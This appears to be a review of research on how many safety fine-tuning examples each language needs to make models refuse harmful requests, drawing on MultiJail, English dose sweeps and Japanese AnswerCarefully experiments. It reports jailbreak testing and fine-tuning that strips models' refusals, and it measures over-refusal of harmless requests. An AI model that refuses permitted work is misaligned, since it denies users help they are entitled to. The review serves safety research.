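# How many safety fine-tuning examples each language needs

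## What a dose-response curve for refusals measures

A large language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. Companies turn such models into assistants like ChatGPT and train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with building a weapon. Part of that training uses safety examples, which pair a harmful request with a safe response, usually a refusal. The refusals are often less reliable in other languages than in English, especially in languages with little text on the web. Safety examples in those languages cost money to write, translate and check, so it is useful for developers to know how many each language needs.

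In pharmacology, a dose-response curve relates the amount of a drug to the size of its effect. For refusals, the dose is the number of distinct safety examples in one language that developers use in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Repeating an example does not raise the dose. The response is the share of harmful requests in that language that the model still answers.

No known study has traced a full dose-response curve for each of several languages, and safety research outside English is thin. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that even Mandarin Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as much safety research as English. It also examined 24 top-ranking models with public technical reports. Twenty had wide multilingual support, but only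 five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful output from a model).

### From base model to refusing assistant

Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same kind. It has no consistent tendency to refuse.

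The next step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts and the responses they want, then adjust the model to make each word of those responses more probable. Training on ordinary prompts and helpful responses produces an assistant that follows instructions, including harmful ones. To teach it to refuse, developers add safety examples. A simple one might pair a request for help breaking into a neighbour's bank account with a reply that declines, explains that this would be theft, and perhaps suggests something lawful.

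A language model can write the safety examples. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT generate inappropriate requests on many topics and in different tones, each with a response explaining what was wrong with it. ChatGPT then translated each pair into nine other languages. The training set held 50 pairs per language, 500 in all, and three in ten were safety examples. The rest were ordinary questions with helpful answers, included to keep the model from overfitting to safety. The dose was therefore 15 safety examples per language, which is easy to misread as 50 or 500.

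Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. For safety, the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer. Training raises the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer, and uses a frozen copy of the original model as a reference to keep the new model from drifting too far from it. Unlike an SFT example, a DPO pair includes a sample of what to avoid, so there is no reason to expect a hundred DPO pairs to have the same effect as a hundred SFT examples.

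### Scoring the replies

To measure the effect, researchers send the trained model a fixed set of harmful requests that were not in its training data, and label each reply. Another language model now does most of the labelling. The harmful-compliance rate, which papers often call the attack success rate or unsafe rate, is the share of these requests that the model answers harmfully. The refusal rate is the share it declines.

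These two rates need not add up to 100%, because some replies are incoherent or off-topic and are neither refusals nor answers. Deng and colleagues classed such replies as invalid. When they tested ChatGPT in Javanese, 80% of the replies were safe, 8.6% were unsafe and 11.4% were invalid. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, instead defined compliance as one minus the refusal rate, so invalid replies have no category of their own and can distort the results. Studies also differ in what they count as harmful. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, scored replies from 0 to 3 and counted only those that scored 3, which gave clear and useful help with the harmful request. A reply that endorsed the harmful idea without practical detail scored 2 and did not count, though another study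 might well have called it unsafe.

A model that refuses everything has a harmful-compliance rate of zero but is useless, so researchers also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, sent harmful and harmless requests to three open models in 23 languages. In Yoruba, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. In Khmer it refused fewer harmful requests, 31.1%, but only 7% of harmless ones. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reports that too many safety examples can cause over-refusal, so a fall in harmful compliance is an improvement only if the model still answers harmless requests.

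### Resource tiers and MultiJail

A low-resource language is one with little text in a model's training data. Developers seldom publish their mix of languages, so researchers usually estimate it from the web archive Common Crawl, which runs a language detector over its pages and publishes the percentage in each language. Deng and colleagues called a language high-resource if its share was above 1%, medium-resource if it was between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it was below 0.1%. Many later safety studies have adopted these cut-offs.

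They used these tiers to build MultiJail, a widely used test of refusals across languages. It has 315 harmful prompts in English: 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 that are the opening sentences of red-teaming conversations published by Anthropic. Native speakers translated all 315 into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample. Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese represent the high tier, Arabic, Korean and Thai the medium tier, and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese the low tier. Including English, the set has 3,150 prompts. A tester can send them unchanged or add a jailbreak, an instruction designed to get round the model's training. Yoo and colleagues were among the researchers still using the set in 2026.

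When the prompts included no jailbreak, ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 4.3% of them in the high tier, 11.3% in the medium tier and 14.9% in the low tier. Much of this increase comes from one low-tier language, Bengali, at 28.3%. Swahili, also in the low tier, had the same rate as Vietnamese in the high tier, 7.9%.

Bengali has since moved up a tier. Yoo and colleagues applied the same cut-offs to Common Crawl's figures for November 2024, which made Bengali medium-resource and Indonesian, formerly medium, high-resource. (They still listed Bengali as low-resource when describing MultiJail.) Counting Bengali as medium-resource in the 2023 results gives an average of 15.6% for the medium tier and 8.3% for the low tier, which reverses their order even though the replies are the same. The tiers describe single languages badly, but they describe groups tolerably well, and larger sets of languages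 give stronger evidence of a link between resources and safety. In a preliminary test by Deng and colleagues with 30 languages, though only 15 prompts in each, the unsafe rate rose from about 11% in the high tier to 55% in the low tier. Aziz and colleagues found that refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% to 43.9% across their tiers.

Other researchers sort languages by different measures. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, counted Wikipedia pages and labelled datasets (collections that people have annotated for a language task) and sorted languages into six classes, from 0 (almost nothing) to 5 (English, Spanish and a few others). *BYOL* (2026) sets its tiers by the number of words in FineWeb2, a cleaned corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and describes the boundaries as indicative. The FineWeb2 percentages listed in *Apertus*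 (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, are higher than Common Crawl shares because FineWeb2 leaves out English. Korean, for example, passes the 1% mark in FineWeb2.

| Language | Tier in Deng and colleagues | Tier in Yoo and colleagues | Class in the scheme of Joshi and colleagues | Share of FineWeb2 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | High | High | 4 | 4.80% |
| Korean | Medium | Medium | 4 | 1.27% |
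| Indonesian | Medium | High | 3 | 2.04% |
| Thai | Medium | Medium | 3 | 0.79% |
| Bengali | Low | Medium | 3 | 0.31% |

In *M-GATE*, a benchmark of language proficiency, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) combined web share with ratings of each language's digital tools and institutional standing. They put Korean and Arabic in the top tier on the ground that the leading AI companies invest specially in them. Czech and Indonesian ranked lower despite having larger shares of the web. For refusals, company investment may be more relevant than web share because refusals come from post-training and not from web text, but it is also harder to check from outside.

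Hellina Nigatu and colleagues' review of 150 papers, *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), found little consensus on what "low-resource" means. Lack of data was the most common criterion, but papers also cited a shortage of software tools, speakers or trained experts. Ivanova objected that an influential study of refusals had presented Polish and Thai as mid- or low-resource. Polish belongs to class 4 in the scheme of Joshi and colleagues, and Aziz and colleagues count it as high-resource. A claim that low-resource languages need more or fewer safety examples therefore means little unless the reader knows which languages the study tested.

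### A simple curve

Suppose that researchers fine-tune copies of one model on increasing numbers of safety examples in one language, keep everything else the same, and measure the harmful-compliance rate each time. A simple description of what they might see is

r(n) = p + (s − p) · exp(−n/k)

Here n is the dose and r(n) is the harmful-compliance rate at that dose. The starting rate s is the rate before any safety examples in the language, and the plateau p is the rate at which the curve levels off. The constant k measures how slowly the curve falls. After k examples the rate has fallen about 63% of the way from s to p, and after 3k examples about 95%.

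The formula is an aid to thought, and nobody has established that refusals follow it. A real curve might fall in steps, drop quickly and then fall slowly for a long time, or rise again if the added examples are poor. Even within one language, k and p would change with the model, the training method and the quality of the examples.

On this curve the rate never quite reaches p, so "where it stops falling" needs a margin. Let the saturation point be the dose beyond which further examples, however many, would lower the rate by less than some stated margin m. Solving the formula for that dose gives

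saturation point = k · ln((s − p)/m)

where ln is the natural logarithm. (If s is already within m of p, the saturation point is zero.) The saturation point depends on k, as one would expect, but also on the distance between start and plateau. Of two languages with the same s and the same k, the one with the higher plateau saturates sooner, simply because it has less far to fall.

In these terms, low-resource languages have a larger k if they need more examples, a smaller k if they need fewer, and a higher p if they level off at a worse rate. A language can have both a small k and a high p, so it can need fewer examples and still end up less safe.

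This can mislead, as in a hypothetical case where languages A and B both start at a harmful-compliance rate of 50%. Language A has a plateau of 2% and a k of 250, and language B has a plateau of 20% and a k of 100.

| Safety examples (invented data) | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 34.2% | 31.0% |
| 300 | 16.5% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 20.0% |
| Saturation point, margin of 1 percentage point | about 970 examples | about 340 examples |

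Language B saturates at roughly a third of language A's dose, but its harmful-compliance rate at saturation is ten times as high. A study that used 100 examples per language would find B slightly safer than A, while one that used 1,000 would find B far less safe, and each result would be correct for its dose. About 450 examples would bring the harmful-compliance rate below 10% in language A, but no number of examples would do so in language B.

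Even when the starting rate is known, estimating both k and p requires measurements at no fewer than two doses above zero in each language. With only one, a slow fall towards a low plateau and a fast fall towards a high one can pass through the same point. In practice, more doses are needed because the measured rates are noisy.

### Teaching refusal and extending it

Experiments start with models that differ in how well they already refuse unsafe requests. Llama2-chat and Vicuna, two of the open models that Deng and colleagues tested, both descend from Meta's Llama 2. Meta gave Llama2-chat safety training, and its unsafe rate on MultiJail's English prompts was 0.6%. Vicuna's developers trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4, without specific safety tuning, and its rate was 57%. Safety examples for a model like Vicuna have to teach refusal almost from scratch, even in English.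 *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* studies models of this kind, which follow instructions but have clear safety weaknesses.

ChatGPT in 2023, by contrast, gave unsafe replies to 2 of the 315 prompts in English and to 89 in Bengali. Such a model already responds safely and reliably in English, so Bengali safety examples have to extend that behaviour to Bengali. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT from this starting point, and *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) also starts with chat and instruction-tuned models. The unsafe rate in English then has almost no room to fall, so there is no English curve to compare with the Bengali one. Some open models of 2026 show almost no gap between English and translated prompts, and their unsafe rates may have little room to fall in any language.

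The same dose can therefore mean different things. If 50 Bengali examples were enough for a model that already refuses in English, Bengali might be easy to cover, or the earlier English safety training might have taught the model most of what it needed to refuse in Bengali. The dose counts only the Bengali examples. Comparing that figure with the several hundred English examples that a model like Vicuna needs would make Bengali look easier to cover simply because the first model had already learned to refuse in English. A fair comparison needs the same model, at the same stage of its training, for every language.

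## The English curve: most of the gain within about a thousand examples

The claim that a few hundred safety examples are enough comes from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, an English-language study of models that had no previous safety training. Federico Bianchi and colleagues varied the number of safety examples and kept the rest of the training the same. Later studies also varied the number, using newer models, other training methods and harder tests. Most of their curves also flatten by about a thousand examples, but one was still falling at 63,000.

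### The 2023 experiment

Bianchi and colleagues drew 2,000 questions at random from the Anthropic red-teaming data that also supplied most of MultiJail. GPT-3.5 turned each question into an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a demand for a step-by-step guide, and wrote a safe response to it. The researchers added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of requests with helpful answers. They then fine-tuned three base models on each mixture: LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B from Meta, and Falcon 7B from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. (The numbers give a model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.)

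With no safety examples, LLaMA 7B obeyed nearly every malicious instruction, and the researchers judged 44 of the 50 replies they read unsafe. They traced the whole curve with automatic scorers, chiefly a model they had trained on human ratings of harmfulness from 0 to 4. The average score was already lower with 100 safety examples, or 0.5% of the training mix, and the researchers concluded that 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce harmfulness substantially. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B showed much the same pattern. General ability did not suffer. LLaMA 7B answered 77.2% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

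The experiment measured an average harmfulness score rather than the rate of harmful compliance, so it is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for its plateau. It also stopped at 2,000 examples and tested only direct requests, without jailbreaks.

### Later curves

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how the rate of unsafe replies changed with the number of safety examples. They first fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca to get a model that followed instructions but had no safety training. They then trained copies of it on 600 to 1,800 safety examples, in steps of 200, and used a classifier to judge the replies to 2,000 harmful prompts. The unsafe rate was 2.75% at 600 examples, 1.85% at 800, 1.00% at 1,000 and 0.70% at 1,800.

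That is a fall from 55 replies to 20 between 600 and 1,000 examples, and from 20 to 14 over the next 800. The second drop is small enough to be chance. If the rate at 1,800 examples is close to the plateau, the saturation point for a margin of one percentage point lies between 800 and 1,000. The rates are very low partly because the training examples and test prompts came from the same data set. The curve is probably steepest below 600 examples, the smallest number measured.

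*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested smaller numbers of safety examples. Kim and Kim took 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 examples from the data that Bianchi and colleagues had released, added 1,024 Alpaca instructions, and trained four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With 256 safety examples, the models complied with 0% to 6% of the direct harmful requests in two standard test sets. With 2,048, they complied with 0% to 4%, so eight times as many examples lowered compliance by a few percentage points at most. Compliance sometimes rose when more examples were added. On one of the test sets, one version of Mistral 7B complied with 6% of requests after training on 256 examples, 12% after 512, 8% after 1,024 and 4% after 2,048. The developer's own chat version of Mistral 7B complied with 69% of the requests in one test set and 78% in the other.

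Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, need a similar number. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples. Attacks succeeded far less often after 1,000 examples than after 100, though over-refusal rose slightly, and the researchers judged about 1,000 to be sufficient. Before training, harmful requests succeeded 63.3% of the time on average, across plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak. Training on 1,000 examples of the better kinds reduced this to between 4% and 7.3%. The researchers made those examples by inserting 200 harmful questions into 20 jailbreak templates, so they were less varied than 1,000 separately written examples would be.

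The exception is a DPO experiment by Guan, Chen and Pan (2026). In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, on up to 63,094 preference pairs. Before this training, the model gave harmful replies to only 6.1% of direct harmful requests, so they tested it with a jailbreak that tries to suppress refusals. They used both an unfiltered public set of preference pairs and a subset filtered so that every pair has one safe and one unsafe response.

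| Preference pairs | Approximate number of updates | Harmful compliance, original pairs | Harmful compliance, filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| 100 | 2 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 4 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 16 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 | 40 | 25.0% | – |
| 5,406 (all filtered pairs) | 40 | – | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 19.8% | – |
| 20,000 | 160 | 16.3% | – |
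| 40,000 | 310 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 (all original pairs) | 490 | 9.9% | – |

Here the first thousand pairs brought only 14% of the eventual gain with the original data and about a third with the filtered data. The harder test is one likely reason, and the amount of training is another. The model was updated once every 256 pairs, over two passes through the data, so 1,000 pairs produced only about eight updates. Bianchi and colleagues made up to four passes over more than 20,000 examples, which allowed over 600 updates at every dose. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their curve combines the effects of more data and more training. A thousand pairs might have done much better with more passes.

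### Over-refusal rises with the dose

Bianchi and colleagues found that LLaMA 7B, when fine-tuned with 2,000 safety examples, replied overcautiously to more than half of 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" They suspected that the training data had too few harmless requests of this kind.

Kim and Kim found that the increase depends on how the refusals are worded. They prepared each safety response in three forms: a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", the refusal followed by an explanation of the danger, and the explanation alone. The table shows the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered properly after fine-tuning on each form. Partial refusals did not count as answers.

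| Safety examples | Stock refusal only | Refusal and explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 46% | 40% | 65% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 71% |
| 1,024 | 25% | 36% | 67% |
| 2,048 | 18% | 34% | 66% |

When trained on stock refusals alone, the model lost more than half of its remaining helpfulness on these requests between 256 and 2,048 examples, while its harmful compliance could barely fall any further. When trained on explanations alone, it stayed almost as helpful. Kim and Kim argue that a stock phrase at the start of a reply teaches the model to react to alarming words and pay less attention to what the request means. To test this, they added the phrase only to training responses to requests containing a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, compared with 88% when no response had the phrase. When they chose other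 words, such as "drug" or "steal", the model still answered 88% to 90% of the harmless "shoot" requests.

In the sweep by Li and colleagues, over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0% from 600 to 1,800 examples, which seems to contradict the other results. But over-refusal may have already levelled off by 600 examples, or the test may have been mild. When they trained the same starting model on 2,400 safety examples, it refused an average of 56% of the harmless requests across five public over-refusal tests.

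Including harmless requests in the training mix greatly reduces over-refusal but makes the model less safe. Li and colleagues replaced half of the 2,400 safety examples with harmless requests that look harmful, each with a helpful answer. Over-refusal fell from 56% to 28%, while the average unsafe rate rose from 2.1% to 4.4%. Adding just 100 harmless requests to 1,000 safety examples had a comparable effect on the reasoning model of Zhang, Loye and colleagues. Over-refusal fell from as much as 54.7% to at most 12%, while the attack success rate rose from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%. Some of the safety a model gains from training on refusals alone therefore comes from refusing indiscriminately.

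### Repairing refusal and installing it

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's existing refusals. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and the models then complied with nearly everything. They tried to undo the damage with one safety example, which paired a request for a way to bypass system security checks with a short refusal. They used an algorithm to select this example from 256 candidates and repeated it ten times in training.

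| Model | Harmful compliance at first | After harmful fine-tuning | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair worked equally well after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples, and it barely changed the models' performance on other tasks. Further safety examples added little safety and began to reduce task performance. GPT-4.1 was given ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts no fewer. The choice of example mattered. On Llama 2, three broadly worded refusals each reduced harmful compliance from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, while a refusal about malware reduced it only to 16.4%.

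In the simple curve r(n), the constant k is well below one example here, and the plateau is near the model's rate before the damage. Mistral and Qwen ended up at most a few percentage points safer than they had been originally. Most of the original safety training probably survived the harmful fine-tuning, which overrode it without erasing it. If the single example had taught refusal from nothing, we would not expect each model to return to roughly its own earlier level.

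Zhang, He and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why one example can stand in for many. For any training example, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters most quickly alters the probability of the response. They split the gradient of a safety example into separate components and ranked these by their strengths, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ. The share of the gradient's energy in the k strongest components (k here is a count of components, unrelated to the constant in the curve) is

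CER(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

For Llama 3.1 8B, the 20 strongest of the gradient's thousands of components held 92% of its energy, so the example pushes the model in only a few directions. Other safety examples push it in largely the same directions. The overlap between the gradient of one general refusal and the average gradient of the whole candidate set was between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the model and the refusal, where 1 is complete overlap. More examples would then mostly repeat the first.

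They also prove, under simplifying assumptions about the shape of the loss (the quantity that training reduces), that the number of updates needed for the repair depends on the number of directions that matter, not on the size of the model. Consistent with this, Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes. However, the proof does not establish how many distinct examples a model needs.

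All of this evidence comes from models that had already been through safety training, so it does not show what a single example would do for a base model. It fits the idea that repair takes few examples because the refusals are still there to recover. Teaching a base model to refuse may also partly draw out what it learned from ordinary text. LLaMA 7B without any safety examples gave safe replies when Bianchi and colleagues asked for its opinion of a hateful claim, though it would argue for the same claim if instructed to. Kim and Kim got base models to refuse without fine-tuning by placing five sample exchanges in the prompt, three of which declined a harmful request. Llama 3.1 8B then complied with 6% or less of the direct harmful requests.

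A base model, then, can recognise many harmful requests and produce a refusal. It still has to learn to refuse by default, across many wordings, without also refusing harmless requests. Li and colleagues similarly argue that a model learns what harmful content looks like in pre-training but needs safety training to learn where the boundary lies. A repaired model had already learned that boundary before it was damaged, which would explain why a single example is enough to repair it when hundreds are useful for a base model. But a proper test would train a base model and a damaged chat model from the same family on the same small numbers of examples.

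### What "a few hundred" depends on

The wording of the safety examples affects how well the training generalizes. Bianchi and colleagues also trained models on their examples in the original question form, and these models complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions. An even mixture of questions and instructions worked about as well as instructions alone. Five hundred examples in a single format can therefore provide less protection than five hundred in varied formats.

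Li and colleagues measured how much variety in the training examples improves safety. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme, such as biological weapons or legal loopholes. They counted a feature as safety-related if it was active more often on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones. They then built a training set by repeatedly choosing the prompt that added the most new safety-related features per word. A model trained on 1,200 examples chosen this way gave unsafe replies to 10.0% of the jailbreak prompts in one benchmark, compared with 19.7% for a model trained on 1,200 examples chosen at random from the same source. The difference on plain harmful prompts was smaller, 2.2% against 3.5%.

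For reasoning models, the training responses need as much care as the requests. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that many apparently safe responses rejected the harmful request but wavered over the jailbreak's framing, such as whether to adopt the requested character. In a comparison of 250-example training sets, removing this wavering along with other faults in the reasoning reduced attack success from 45% to 21%. Removing only the other faults did not reduce it.

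Another experiment used 1,000 examples, each with an empty chain of thought and the same fixed refusal. Fine-tuning on them left average attack success unchanged at 63.3% on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but reduced it from 60.0% to 1.3% on Qwen3-14B.

Model size seems to matter less than these differences between families, at least for direct requests. Kim and Kim repeated their 256-example training on models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and none complied with more than 10% of the requests in either test set.

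Safety examples made up 0.5% to 9% of the training mix in Bianchi and colleagues' study and 20% to 67% in Kim and Kim's. Both studies raised the share and the number of safety examples together, so their results cannot separate their effects. A Portuguese study, discussed in the next section, varied the share of general data.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, can change the result as much as the number of examples. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best for their reasoning model. With the same examples and a fifth of that learning rate, attacks succeeded substantially more often. At much higher learning rates, both safety and reasoning got worse.

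Two results from Li and colleagues suggest how large the learning rate's effect can be. After training on 1,200 random examples at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, their model gave unsafe replies to 19.7% of one benchmark's jailbreak prompts. After 2,400 random examples from the same source at 10⁻⁵, the figure was 2.5%. The second run also used twice as many examples in total and a different number per update, but doubling the total beyond 1,000 made little difference in their sweep, so the learning rate probably accounts for much of the gap.

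Finally, the plateau depends on the test. When Kim and Kim trained Llama 3.1 8B on 256 refusals with explanations, it complied with 2% of the direct requests in each of their two main test sets. On four harder benchmarks, which include jailbreaks, it complied with 11% to 27% of requests. A researcher who tested only direct requests would conclude that 256 examples were nearly enough.

### Where larger data sets still help

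Data beyond the first thousand or two examples has its clearest effect on jailbreaks. Li and colleagues compared random sets of 2,400 examples with the full data sets they were drawn from, using the same settings and two passes for both. One of the full sets was TRIDENT-Edge, which has about 19,000 harmful prompts with safe responses. For Qwen3.5-9B, the full set lowered the unsafe rate on one benchmark's jailbreak prompts from 6.8% to 2.3%. On the same benchmark's plain prompts, the rate fell only from 1.8% to 1.7%.

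WildJailbreak, which has 262,000 examples and includes harmless requests, gave less consistent results. Training on the full set cut the Llama model's unsafe rate on those jailbreak prompts from 33.1% to 14.9%, but Qwen3.5-9B's rate rose slightly, from 10.7% to 12.3%. As in the DPO experiment, a larger set also meant more updates, so some of the gains may come from longer training.

Even where more examples help, their source can matter more. After fine-tuning on 2,400 randomly chosen examples from TRIDENT-Edge, the Llama model gave unsafe replies to 1.4% of the same jailbreak prompts, about a tenth of its rate after fine-tuning on all 262,000 from WildJailbreak. Guan and colleagues found the same with preference pairs. On Llama 3.1 8B, the 5,406 filtered pairs reduced harmful compliance under the refusal-suppressing jailbreak to zero, while the 63,094 original pairs left it at 12.5%.

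## Experiments that vary the amount of safety data outside English

The closest non-English equivalent to Bianchi and colleagues' curve comes from a Japanese experiment that tested three amounts of safety data. The rate of unsafe replies was still falling at the largest amount. Other studies varied the amount by copying the same examples, diluting them with ordinary data, or comparing one fixed amount with none. No known experiment compares how much safety data different languages need before adding more stops helping.

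### Three doses in Japanese

*AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 1,800 Japanese questions with reference answers. Annotators wrote the questions from scratch, and 27% of the set has some culture-specific content, which a translated English set would probably miss. The researchers fine-tuned LLM-jp-13B-v2.0, an open Japanese model with 13 billion parameters, on about 132,000 ordinary examples in Japanese and English, plus 0, 762 or 1,464 safety examples. GPT-4 scored the model's replies to 336 other questions on a scale of 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a safety violation. In further runs, the researchers included each safety example 16 times in the training data.

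| Distinct safety examples | Violations, each example included once | Violations, each example included 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.5% | – |
| 762 | 35.7% | 21.8% |
| 1,464 | 27.4% | 15.3% |

With each example included once, the violation rate fell by 1.15 percentage points per hundred examples up to 762, and by 1.18 points per hundred after that. Because the curve does not level off, we cannot estimate its plateau by fitting the simple formula r(n). With a margin of one percentage point, a curve through the first and last points has a saturation point of about 11,500 examples if the plateau is zero, and about 3,900 if it is 20%. Both curves pass within three percentage points of the measured rate at 762 examples, a gap small enough to be sampling error with 336 test questions.

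Both figures are several times the 500 to 1,000 examples that were enough in English, but this is weak evidence that Japanese needs more. The violation rate covers much more than compliance with harmful requests, because AnswerCarefully also tests for bias, misinformation and the risks of treating a chatbot as a person. One question is "Are you married?", and the reference answer explains that the assistant is an AI. Learning to handle all of this may take more examples than learning to refuse requests for help with crimes. The two amounts of data also come from successive releases of the data set. The second slightly revised the categories and supplied the test questions, which may have favoured the larger amount.

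The share of replies that were safe but useless, which score 3, stayed between 10% and 13% at all three amounts of safety data, so evasive replies do not explain the improvement. Scores on a general Japanese conversation test rose slightly, from 3.64 to 3.84 out of 10. Neither measure tests over-refusal directly, because neither uses harmless questions that sound dangerous. *AnswerCarefully Dataset*, the project page of NII-LLMC, the research centre that publishes the data, lists a separate set of borderline questions released in February 2026.

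In an earlier workshop talk on safety measures for language models, *大規模言語モデル（LLM）における安全性対策*, Sekine (2025) compared smaller amounts of safety data using three replies to a request for a brutal way to kill someone. Without safety examples, the second version of LLM-jp listed ten methods. With 244 examples it refused in one sentence, and with 900 it refused and gave a reason. These replies suggest that a few hundred examples can change the response to a blatantly harmful request, but one prompt is little evidence of how often the model refuses.

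### Copies of the same examples

Including each example 16 times had a larger effect than doubling the number of distinct examples. The model trained on 762 examples, each included 16 times, had a violation rate of 21.8%, compared with 27.4% for the model trained on 1,464 examples, each included once. More distinct examples still lowered the violation rate when the number of copies was the same, as the right-hand column of the table shows.

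Katsumata, Kodama and Miyao (2025) varied the number of copies much further in *日本語大規模言語モデルの有用性と安全性の両立に向けたチューニング手法の検証*, a study of how to make Japanese models both useful and safe. They mixed 1,464 AnswerCarefully examples with 651,713 ordinary ones and fine-tuned a newer 13-billion-parameter model, llm-jp-3-13b, on the mixture. The model answered each test question five times.

| Copies of each safety example | Safety data relative to ordinary data | Harmful replies | Questions with at least one harmful reply in five |
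|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 18.5% | 37.8% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 17.5% | 41.4% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 7.1% | 23.2% |
| 16 | 3.6% | 5.9% | 18.2% |
| 64 | 14.4% | 5.8% | 17.6% |
| 256 | 57.5% | 4.5% | 13.7% |
| 1,024 | 230% | 6.7% | 18.5% |

This is the longest sweep known outside English, and its results level off somewhere between 4 and 16 copies of the data. Every point above zero used the same 1,464 distinct examples, so the curve shows how much training the model needed to learn what it could from them, but not how many different examples Japanese needs.

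A second stage of the experiment suggests that new data could still help after copying had stopped reducing harmful replies. Katsumata and colleagues took the model trained on 16 copies and applied DPO with 67,853 new safety pairs, built from about 21,000 machine-written prompts. Harmful replies fell from 5.9% to 2.6%. DPO with pairs that taught only usefulness left the rate at 5.6%, so the safety pairs probably caused the drop. Because the training method changed along with the data, the result is not another point on the same curve, but it shows that the model could go below the roughly 6% at which the rate had levelled off in Japanese.

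### Counts and shares

The two Japanese studies also show why the number of safety examples alone cannot predict their effect. A single copy of 1,464 examples cut violations from 44.5% to 27.4% in the older model. In the newer model, a similar set of the same size cut harmful replies only from 18.5% to 17.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The newer model started from a lower rate and was also trained on five times as much ordinary data. It learned from batches of 64 examples, and only about one batch in seven would have contained a safety example. When the safety set was included four times, it made up nearly the same share of the training data as in the older study, and harmful replies fell by more than half.

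Let n be the number of safety examples and g the number of ordinary ones. The safety share is then

q = n/(n + g)

Bianchi and colleagues and Suzuki and colleagues kept the number of ordinary examples, g, fixed and raised the number of safety examples, n, which also raised the safety share, q. Researchers can instead vary q while keeping the total, n + g, fixed, so that each added safety example replaces an ordinary one. A change in the model's behaviour may then come from the extra safety data or from the missing ordinary data. Researchers can also lower q by adding ordinary data, without changing the amount of safety data.

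Four training runs would help separate the effect of the number of safety examples from the effect of their share of the training data. A researcher could mix either 500 or 1,000 safety examples with either 10,000 or 20,000 ordinary examples. If only the share matters, 500 safety examples with 10,000 ordinary ones should work as well as 1,000 with 20,000. The amount of ordinary data should make no difference if only the number of safety examples matters. No known study outside English has done this, and neither did the English sweeps in the previous section.

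### Self-Defence: 15 safety examples in each of ten languages

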